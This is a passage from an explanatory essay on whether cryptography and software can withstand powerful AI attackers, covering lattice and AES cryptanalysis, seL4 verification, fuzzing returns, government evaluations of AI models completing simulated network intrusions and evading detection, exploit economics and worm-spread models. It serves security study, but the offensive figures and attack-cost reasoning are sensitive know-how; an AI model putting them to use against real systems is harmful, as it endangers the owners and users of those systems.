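The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The model made the best attack of its type on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack does not work on the full ten rounds, and even on seven it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

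*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 191 tasks, mostly schemes that had failed to become standards. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes for which people already knew practical attacks. Each model also broke the full-strength versions of between 6 and 12 of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack. One model found an error in the published security proof for a scheme called KINDI, so a proof that only human referees have read may be wrong.

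The most important result so far came on 30 November 2026 and concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. The official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, gave a reason for confidence in it: the best known attacks did not use this structure (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that uses the structure and runs in quasi-polynomial time, so as keys get longer, the work eventually grows far more slowly than for the older, exponential attacks.

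An attack that is eventually faster, as keys grow, can still be slower at the key sizes in use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps for a key of size n and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). For n = 512, the old attack takes about 2¹⁵⁴ steps and the new one takes 2⁷²⁹. The new one is faster only when n exceeds about 7,000. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes a similar situation, in which the new attack needs vastly more computation than the old ones at the sizes in use. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the standards, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

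In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available but says it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. This assessment seems fair, because the two standards are no easier to break than before, but one reason for trusting them has gone.

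AI systems have also settled open problems in pure mathematics. Anthropic's list includes the Jacobian conjecture and several of Paul Erdős's problems. These results weaken the argument that a shortcut can't exist because humans have looked for decades without finding one, but they are not evidence that one does exist. Every well-posed conjecture is either true or false, so there is an answer to find, but a fast attack on AES may not exist, in which case no intelligence will find one. If much stronger AI systems search for one and fail, confidence in AES should go up. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, says in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts like these are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more.

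Checking the results slows research down. The AES attack took the model a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to verify. But that delay doesn't protect against a practical attack, because a thief can test one by running it and seeing whether the message becomes readable.

### Software with a proof

Formal verification applies mathematical proof to programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of the system and decides which programs can use which parts of the machine. A team in Australia finished the main proof in 2009. They wrote a specification in formal logic of what the kernel should do in every situation, and proved that its C code never does anything the specification does not allow. A program called Isabelle checked every step. The proof rules out whole classes of flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which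 attackers have long used to take over machines.

The C code is about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000. The work took about 20 person-years and uncovered 144 bugs in the C code. Later proofs showed that the specification keeps programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission. For some processors, they also showed that the machine code matches the C, which removes the need to trust the compiler that translates C into machine code. The remaining assumptions are that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, that some start-up and low-level code is correct, and that the specification captures what the owner wants.

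Proof matters because testing can miss rare events. In the quantum circuits that Li and colleagues designed, an error could occur about once in ten billion runs. Random trials would almost never reveal it, so the researchers calculated an upper bound on its probability.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested seL4 and other verified software in a programme called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. At the start, a red team of hired hackers took over an ordinary small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software of the quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. In the helicopter test, DARPA gave the red team control from the start of the part of the computer that ran the camera. After six weeks, the team could crash that part but could not get out of it to interfere with the flight. One team's failure proves little by itself, but it is what the proof would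 lead us to expect.

Large programs are hard to verify because of their size. The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines of code, and verifying it at seL4's rate would take about 92,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, because a proof checker applies the same fixed rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Anthropic published its main lattice claims in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a machine can check. But Cryptography Engineering warns that such a proof is very sensitive to how the theorem is worded, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert. Software has the same problem, because a program can be correctly proven to meet a specification that is itself wrong.

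### Getting round a proof

A side channel is information that a system gives away by accident while it works. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives the example of a gate keypad with the paint worn off four of its digits. In a naive version of RSA, the computer goes through the secret key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for every 1, so the time it takes depends on the key. An attacker who measures many such times can work out the key without factoring anything.

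In 2023 researchers at KTH in Sweden did something similar to a version of Kyber with side-channel protection. They trained a neural network on signals leaked from the device, and it recovered bits of the message with a probability above 99%, as SC Magazine's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks, researchers* reports. Kyber's mathematics was unaffected, although headlines announced that AI had cracked the algorithm.

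Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips. A chip stores bits as tiny electric charges in closely packed rows, and reading one row hundreds of thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows, flipping some bits from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. A program can therefore change memory it has no permission to access. In 2014, researchers reported causing such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and the following year a team at Google used the effect to take control of a Linux computer. Chip makers have since added defences, but researchers have bypassed several of them.

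The seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly if memory keeps what the kernel writes to it. Rowhammer would violate that assumption without exposing an error in the proof. The seL4 proofs don't cover timing at all. Lohn thought a very intelligent attacker would most likely exploit physical effects like these, and there is no complete list of them. Some of these gaps can be closed, though. Programmers can write encryption code whose running time doesn't depend on the key, and buyers can choose memory that corrects its own errors.

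### No perfect flaw-finder

A theorem also limits the search for flaws. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly answer, for every possible program, a question about what that program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This includes whether a program has a security flaw. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first in isolation and publishes the user's passwords if the first ever stops. The second program is dangerous exactly when the first one stops, so a perfect flaw-finder would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

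Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow every state the machine can be in. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to check in practice. Practical tools therefore miss some flaws, raise false alarms, sometimes fail to answer, or handle only certain kinds of program.

Under Rice's theorem, even a superintelligent attacker cannot have a method that is sure to find a flaw in every flawed program, and a defender cannot have one that certifies every safe program, but the consequences for the two differ. The attacker needs only one flaw and can do very well with a tool that misses most of them. The defender can choose which program to run, and the theorem rules out only a method that works for *all* programs. The seL4 team, for example, wrote a program simple enough to prove correct.

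### Does hardness limit intelligence?

Some sceptics think results like these limit AI much more generally. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that a problem is equally hard for every possible solver, so hard problems limit a superintelligent system just as they limit us. One of its examples is finding the shortest route through many cities. Pebblebed admits that the P versus NP question is open, but notes that serious researchers expect P and NP to differ.

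In a related argument about AI that designs better AI, the technologist Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself, and progress would gradually stop.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which an agent rarely needs in the real world. For example, a known route through 1,904,711 cities is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An agent can also use more hardware, exploit special features of the particular case, or change the problem into an easier one. Small advantages can also add up. Chess is formally hard, but computers beat every human at it without having solved it. Gwern quotes the computer scientist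 Scott Aaronson's remark that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

Gwern has the stronger general argument, but his reply is much weaker against encryption. A route that is nearly the shortest is nearly as good as the best one, whereas an AES key with one wrong bit produces gibberish and gives no hint that it was close. Keys are also chosen at random, so an attacker can't count on an easy case. Computational hardness protects people best when someone has deliberately designed a problem so that a nearly correct answer is useless. Most of an attacker's tasks, such as persuading an employee or planning a route through a network, are not problems of this kind.

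Pebblebed's argument also has a gap between P versus NP and the security of real ciphers. Nobody has shown that factoring, or the lattice problems behind the new standards, are among the hardest problems in NP, and most experts think they are not. Even if P and NP differ, RSA could still be broken, as it would be by a large enough quantum computer. Gwern adds that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Without any breakthrough in mathematics, America's National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped private cables and stolen keys.

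### Questions to ask of an "unbreakable" system

1. **Does the claim rest on a theorem or on failed attempts to break the system?** For a theorem, ask what it assumes and whether a machine has checked it. For failed attempts, ask who tried, for how long, and whether strong AI systems were among them.
2. **How close have the best attacks come?** In AES-128 they reach seven rounds of ten. For HAWK, the answer changed within 60 hours.
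3. **Does the protection depend on the kind of computer the attacker has?** RSA's does. A one-time pad's doesn't.
4. **How long does the secret have to last, and how quickly could the owner replace the scheme?** CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that any one of them can be swapped out fast. Neither measure helps with messages that an attacker recorded earlier under a single scheme that later fails.
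5. **Can the attacker get the same result without touching the mathematics?** Check where the key and the readable message exist unprotected, and what the hardware leaks.

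## Estimating what more computing adds to finding and exploiting flaws

An attacker who can't break a cipher can look for a flaw in the program that uses it, and no theorem gives the number of such flaws. How many more would the attacker find with ten times as much computing?

The best measurements come from fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. A crash often shows that the program has mishandled its memory in a way an attacker could use. Google began fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines in December 2016, and by 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects.

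### What more machines add to a random search

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. These fuzzers search in a slightly more directed way than pure chance, because they keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and make random changes to it. The largest experiment ran for six hours on each of 263 programs, which had 58 million lines of code in total. Another covered 25 programs that each contained a known flaw.

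Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by recording when a fuzzer made each discovery and dividing those times by 2, 4, 8 and so on. This assumes perfect coordination, but real machines lose time sharing their discoveries, so the results overstate what an attacker would gain from adding machines.

More machines find the same flaws proportionally sooner. In the 25 programs, one machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of flaws that 512 machines would expose in under a minute. But in a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the number of machines adds only about the same number of further flaws, so each new flaw requires exponentially more machines than the last. The returns were even worse for some programs, such as Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, where 64 machines reached no more of the program's code in 45 minutes than 8 machines did.

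The reason is that some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, then n inputs find on average

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

flaws. A flaw almost certainly stays hidden while n is far below 1/pᵢ, and almost certainly turns up once n is far above it. Imagine a program with three flaws that one input in a million triggers, three that one in ten million triggers, three that one in a hundred million triggers, and so on. Each tenfold increase in inputs reaches the next group, so it adds about three flaws. Böhme and Falk's measurements suggest that real flaws follow roughly this pattern, with a few easy ones and a very large number of hard ones. If every flaw were equally easy to trigger, the law would not hold.

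Their worked example starts with Google finding nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines. It then runs 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five critical flaws. If the law holds, a tenfold increase is worth 2.5 flaws:

| Increase in machines | Further flaws found, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.75 |
| 10 times | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 |

The last row would take 25 million machines.

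This result applies to random search, and a smarter search can do better. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing this check, but someone who has read the program can type the four bytes. Reading the program raises the probability pᵢ, whereas adding machines raises only n. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher quoted by Böhme and Falk, made the same point about fuzzers, saying that better ways of changing inputs can reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude.

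Even random search can depart from the trend. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed the program libxml2 for three months, the rate of discovery unexpectedly jumped and then settled into a new, steeper trend. Extrapolating from the first few days would have overstated the program's safety.

### Whether language models escape the law

Language models can read code, which is a reason to expect them to do better. The most detailed public evidence on how computing affects their hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. It built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

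AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later figures put it at 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between two and three means nothing, and even the rise from three to six could partly be luck.

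Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range on fewer than 30 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would therefore have suggested that none of them could finish it.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measured the effect more precisely on a larger set of narrow tasks, each of which tests one skill. The success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. To illustrate, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which is about 5 points per doubling, or 18 points per tenfold increase.

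So language models still follow the logarithmic pattern, at least on these tasks. The cause may be similar to the one in fuzzing. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so each larger budget lets the agent complete another group of harder tasks.

A logarithmic pattern protects nobody if the attacker starts from a very low cost. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10. A criminal who expected to make a million dollars from a break-in could double that budget ten times and still spend only about $10,000. The success rate wouldn't necessarily keep rising through all ten doublings, since extra tokens eventually only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI's, has proposed dividing the total cost of all attempts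 by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises again, so an attacker would do best to stop each attempt near the budget where it is lowest and start a new one.

Starting again after a failed attempt is effective if nobody is watching. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

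Better models also gain more from the same increase in computing. AISI measured the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, that length rose from 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to about 14 for the best models. The effect of a tenfold increase in computing therefore changes with each new model, and AISI's older measurements probably understate the current effect.

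### What the tests leave out

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access, the designers planted flaws for it to find, and no defenders or defensive software try to stop it. It also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Alarms might make a large difference, because an attacker who gets ten attempts in a test may get only one against a company that notices the first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which included some defences, agents disguised malicious code well enough to get it past protection on individual machines. But they also left warning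 signs, overlooked less obvious ways in, and did much better on some runs than on others.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports newer results, on real products instead of a simulated network. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the models 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

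| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are rough, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Still, Astra did much better than Sol and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. Neither model succeeded against a fully hardened target. Astra, the newer model, barely improved at avoiding detection, a skill that AISI's range does not test. It scored 52% on separate tasks that tested this skill, compared with 51% for Sol.

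We can no longer learn much from high scores on older tests. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

Claims about speed also need checking. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents have worked 3,600 times faster than people on some security tasks. Many of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes such agents. Across 54 challenges, their agent was 11 times faster than people. It was 799 times faster on the "very easy" challenges but slower on the hardest. However, in their figures people spent almost ten days on the very easy challenges and only about three hours on the hardest, so the human times must reflect something besides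 difficulty, such as waiting before anyone began. The agent dates from 2025 and newer ones are much stronger, but comparing a better agent with the same human times would not fix this problem.

### More tokens or a better model

AISI's results started an argument in April 2026 about whether attackers or defenders will win as AI hacking spreads. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the technology writer Drew Breunig argued that security had become a matter of spending. If a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, he reasoned, defenders must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. He compared this to the "proof of work" behind Bitcoin, in which computers guess numbers until one fits, and whoever makes more guesses wins more often.

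Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes under the name antirez, replied that proof of work was the wrong analogy. In proof of work, every guess has some chance of being right, so enough guesses always succeed. A model that examines the same code many times tries different ideas at first, but eventually runs out of new ones. After that, its intelligence limits what it can find, and extra runs add nothing.

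Sanfilippo's example was a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in the code for SACK, a feature that lets a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived. Understanding it requires combining three observations about the code, none of which is alarming alone. Sanfilippo tried a weaker open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and says it flagged suspicious-looking lines without understanding how they led to a flaw. He also says that moderately strong models are *less* likely than weak ones to report a problem here, because they recognize that each piece is harmless alone but miss how the pieces combine.

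The security company AISLE disagreed and reported that the same small model could reconstruct the flaw when shown the relevant piece of code. But choosing which piece to show the model is a large part of the work, so this is weak evidence that the model could have found the flaw by itself.

The two sides disagree about the probability that a run will find a flaw. If it is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding one, but if it is zero, no amount of spending will help. After 3,000 failed runs, we can conclude only that the probability is likely below 1 in 1,000, so a few failures with a weak model don't show that it could never succeed. The difference between a small chance and none matters because weak models can be very cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with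 the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run.

The data so far support parts of both arguments. Breunig is right that tokens matter, since no model could finish the range with few tokens. Repeated attempts also mattered in the OpenBSD case, where Anthropic says it ran about a thousand searches of the system for under $20,000 in total. But Breunig is wrong that the models showed no sign of diminishing returns, because on AISI's narrow tasks each further gain of the same size requires doubling the tokens.

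His estimate of $12,500 for one attempt by Mythos Preview also looks much too high. It implies $125 per million tokens, compared with 85 cents in AISI's figures for Opus. He probably priced every token as if the model had written it, but most of the tokens an agent uses are earlier text it is rereading, which costs far less. If Mythos cost ten times as much per token as Opus, an attempt would cost only $850.

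The differences between models fit Sanfilippo's claim. With the same budget of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 got halfway through the range on average and Mythos Preview got more than two-thirds of the way. The open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and using more tokens within the budget did not get it further. AISI warns that a stall like this could come from poor planning over long tasks as well as from a lack of hacking skill.

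Breunig's rule would be too optimistic for defenders even if flaw-finding really were a random search. Suppose the defender has fixed every flaw that its own search found, and the attacker runs a fresh search with the same method. Together, the two searches amount to one larger search, and whatever it finds beyond the defender's share is known only to the attacker. In the example with 2.5 flaws for every tenfold increase, an attacker whose search is *a* times the size of the defender's finds on average

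2.5 × log₁₀(1 + a)

new flaws. If the two spend equally, this comes to 0.75. If the attacker spends twice as much it is 1.2, although Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding even one flaw in that case at 15% or less, which seems to be a slip. If the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker, the average falls to 0.1. Outspending an attacker slightly is therefore not enough, because random searches miss different things.

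Defenders have one large advantage. Companies that use the same open-source library can share the cost of searching it for flaws, and each benefits from every fix. Willison (2026), commenting on Breunig's post, noted that this makes such libraries more valuable than private replacements written by an AI. But attackers also benefit when a library is widely used, because one flaw gives them many targets.

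Whoever spends more will probably be first to find the many ordinary flaws, but finding the subtle ones depends on the quality of the model. A defender with an older model could outspend every attacker and still miss a flaw like the one in OpenBSD.

### Whether patching can use up the flaws

Mozilla has tried to find out how many flaws a good model can help remove from its Firefox browser. It first scanned Firefox with Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. Two versions later, it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). The second model was stronger, and Mozilla had also built software that let the model run tests and check its own findings, so the twelvefold increase did not come from computing alone.

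Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. If so, the model's advantage was that it found more flaws, and found them faster, than any human team could have.

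Whether Holley is right depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. If Firefox had about 300 flaws that anyone could realistically find, fixing 271 would leave an attacker with very few to exploit. If it had 30,000, fixing 271 would remove less than 1% of them and barely hinder an attacker.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues from the theory of computing that flaws are dense, and finds no reason to think that the supply is limited in practice. Since nobody will ever find every flaw, it recommends distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can survive a break-in. This is good advice, but the argument is weaker than it looks because a defender only needs to remove the flaws that attackers can find. A program might have an enormous number of flaws and still be safe in practice if nearly all of them would take a century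 to find.

The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose a second team searched the same version of Firefox without seeing Mozilla's list of 271 flaws, and found 100. If 90 of them were on Mozilla's list, Mozilla had probably found about 90% of the total, which would be roughly 300. If only 20 were, it had found about a fifth, and the total would be around 1,350. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For flaws, the estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

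Before AI, the overlap seems to have been small. The RAND research institute studied about 200 secret exploits in 2017 and estimated that other people independently discovered only about 6% of the underlying flaws within a year. Patching the flaws that outsiders found in that time would have left the owner of such a collection with nearly all of its exploits. The overlap may be much higher if attackers and defenders use the same AI models, since models with the same training tend to find the same flaws. That would make patching more effective against ordinary criminals, but not against someone with a better model.

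The jump from 22 flaws to 271 is a reason for caution. After fixing the first 22, Mozilla might have thought that Firefox had few flaws left, at least few that Opus 4.6 could find, but a stronger model then found many more. The count will be reassuring when a new model searches the patched browser and finds few flaws, but only until programmers add more code.

Finding flaws also helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Schneier argued that AI should favour defenders in the long run, because both sides can find a flaw but only the defender can remove it. He expected that software tools would eventually catch flaws before a product's release, and called the period before then "kind of scary". His argument works well for a browser that updates itself within days, but badly for a cheap security camera whose maker has stopped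 issuing updates, because finding a flaw there helps only the attacker.

### From a flaw to an attack

Not every flaw an attacker finds leads to a break-in, because the attacker still has to build an exploit and use it against someone, and either step can fail.

An experiment with Firefox shows the difference between finding a flaw and building an exploit. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for the flaws the model had found in the browser. It produced only two in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but almost useless at exploiting them, so a company that had counted only the flaws found would have missed the much larger change in the ability to exploit them.

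Even these exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic ran them in a test version of the browser without its sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the machine. Irregular had also disabled the sandbox in the browser that Astra exploited. In both cases, a real attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. Without one, finding more ways into the browser would not complete the attack.

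Attackers use few of the flaws that are known. Researchers who examined about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018 found evidence that attackers had used about 5.5% of them. The security company VulnCheck counted 884 flaws that were first reported as used by attackers in 2025, when the main public catalogue added about 48,000. That is a little under 2%, though some of the 884 were published in earlier years. Both figures are too low by an unknown amount because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

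People sometimes use these percentages to argue that finding more flaws will make little difference, but that depends on why attackers ignore the other flaws. Many are in obscure products, require access that an attacker doesn't have, or give control of nothing valuable, and AI will not change that. But attackers may also ignore a flaw because writing a reliable exploit takes a skilled person several weeks and an easier target is available. In that case the percentages are low because expert labour is expensive, and they could rise quickly once a model can do the same work for a few hundred dollars.

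Suppose that out of 1,000 flaws, attackers could profitably use 200 but have enough skilled people to build exploits for only 20. Finding another 9,000 flaws would not increase the number of attacks, because they already have more flaws than they can use. If building each exploit took a tenth of the skilled labor, they could use all 200. They would then be limited by how many attacks they could run and how many victims they could reach before the fixes arrived.

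## Estimating how far an attack could spread and how long it would last

An attacker can reach more victims if each hijacked machine attacks others. A worm is a program that does this by copying itself from machine to machine. How far it gets depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further machines that each compromised machine compromises before someone cleans it. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases. In the simplest model,

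R = attempts per compromised machine × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose each compromised machine makes 200 attempts before its owner cleans it, and 0.4% of them succeed. Then each machine compromises an average of 0.8 others, so R is 0.8. On average, ten initial machines compromise eight more, those eight compromise 6.4 more, and so on, until the outbreak dies out after reaching a total of 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 machines.

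If 0.6% of attempts succeed, R is 1.2. Each round is now bigger than the last, and the worm grows until it runs short of vulnerable machines that it hasn't already taken. In the simplest epidemic model, the share z of vulnerable machines that it eventually takes satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

A vulnerable machine receives an average of Rz successful attacks over the whole outbreak, and the chance that it receives none is e^(−Rz). For R = 1.2, the solution is z = 31%. The table assumes a million vulnerable machines.

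| Chance of success | R | Machines taken in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8 | about 50 |
| 0.45% | 0.9 | about 100 |
| 0.6% | 1.2 | 314,000 (31%) |
| 1% | 2 | 797,000 (80%) |
| 2% | 4 | 980,000 (98%) |

Raising the success rate from 0.4% to 0.6% multiplies the damage by more than 6,000, whereas doubling it from 1% to 2% adds less than a quarter. An improvement in AI hacking therefore matters most if it raises R above 1. Better defence likewise helps most when it brings R back below 1. If owners cleaned their machines twice as fast, each machine would make only 100 attempts, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the outbreak would stop at about 25 machines.

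R does not give the speed of an outbreak. At R = 1.2, a thousandfold increase takes about 38 rounds, which is over five weeks if a round lasts a day and 38 minutes if it lasts a minute. (A faster mind shortens a round only as far as Amdahl's law allows.)

How long the worm lasts depends on whether owners fix the flaw when they remove the worm. The 31% figure assumes they do. If they don't, the worm can reinfect their machines, and in the simplest version of the model the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1 − 1/R. For R = 1.2 that is 17%, and it stays there until R falls.

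The model leaves out a lot:

- It treats all machines as equally easy to reach. Real networks have barriers between them, so a worm might take everything in one company and nothing in the next, or spread mostly through a few well-connected machines.
- It keeps the chance of success fixed. In practice software makers issue fixes and network operators block the worm's traffic, which lowers R, while an attacker who switches to a new flaw raises it again.
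- It covers only the vulnerable machines, which may be a tiny share of all machines. An attacker who finds another flaw also enlarges this group.
- It assumes that the machines attack one another. An attacker who goes after every target from a few computers of their own does not need R to be above 1, or any spreading at all.

### Slammer

The model can be tested against a real outbreak, the Slammer worm of 25 January 2003. Slammer exploited a flaw in a Microsoft database product for which the company had released a fix six months earlier. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines, of which there were at least 75,000.

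Slammer picked its targets at random from about 4.3 billion internet addresses, so only one attempt in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. But an average infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second, so it infected a new machine about every 14 seconds. This predicts a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to what was observed. At that early rate, a machine left infected for an hour would have infected about 250 others (an R of about 250).

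At a steady 8.5 seconds per doubling, the Slammer worm would have reached all 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. It took longer because its own traffic filled the connections. Slammer fitted into one 404-byte message and did not wait for a reply, so bandwidth limited its speed and distance hardly mattered. The fastest infected machine observed made 26,000 attempts a second, and a 100-megabit connection can carry only about 31,000 such messages a second.

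Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion it caused put thousands of cash machines out of service and forced an airline to cancel flights. The worm existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it, and network operators were blocking its traffic within hours. The 75,000 computers it infected were less than a tenth of 1% of those on the internet at the time.

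Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver had predicted worms of this speed in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). They calculated that a well-prepared worm could reach almost every vulnerable machine in about 15 minutes, or possibly in under a minute, and warned that an attacker might control millions of computers. Within a year, Slammer had spread as fast as they predicted. Their prediction covered only machines that share a particular flaw, not the whole internet, and no worm since has held more than a small part of the internet.

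Worms that spread more slowly have lasted much longer. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, infected several million Windows computers. An industry group cut most of them off from the worm's controllers, but the worm was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later because nobody was maintaining them. An attacker who wants a persistent botnet probably gains more from neglected machines than from spreading quickly.

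### Different systems and shared suppliers

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet's variety protects it. The internet consists of many networks joined by millions of routers from different makers, with "no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise".

The model shows why software variety helps so much. Suppose every machine ran the same software and 1.2% of a worm's attempts succeeded, giving an R of 2.4. If only a third of the machines ran that software, and the worm could not identify them, the success rate would fall to 0.4% and R to 0.8. The worm would then infect about 50 machines instead of most of that third.

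But an attacker with a working exploit for each of three equally common systems would bring the figure back to 2.4. Variety is a strong defence while exploits are scarce and expensive, but a model that could write them cheaply would weaken it. Claude Mythos Preview's success with Firefox exploits suggests that this scarcity may not last, at least for ordinary software. Making exploits cheaper is probably the most important way AI could change how far an attack spreads.

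Machines that look different may also depend on the same supplier. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that Microsoft estimated had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. Misra is right that the internet can survive the loss of any part, and it kept carrying traffic that day, but Hürriyet Daily News reports that the fault still grounded flights, knocked out some banks and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals.

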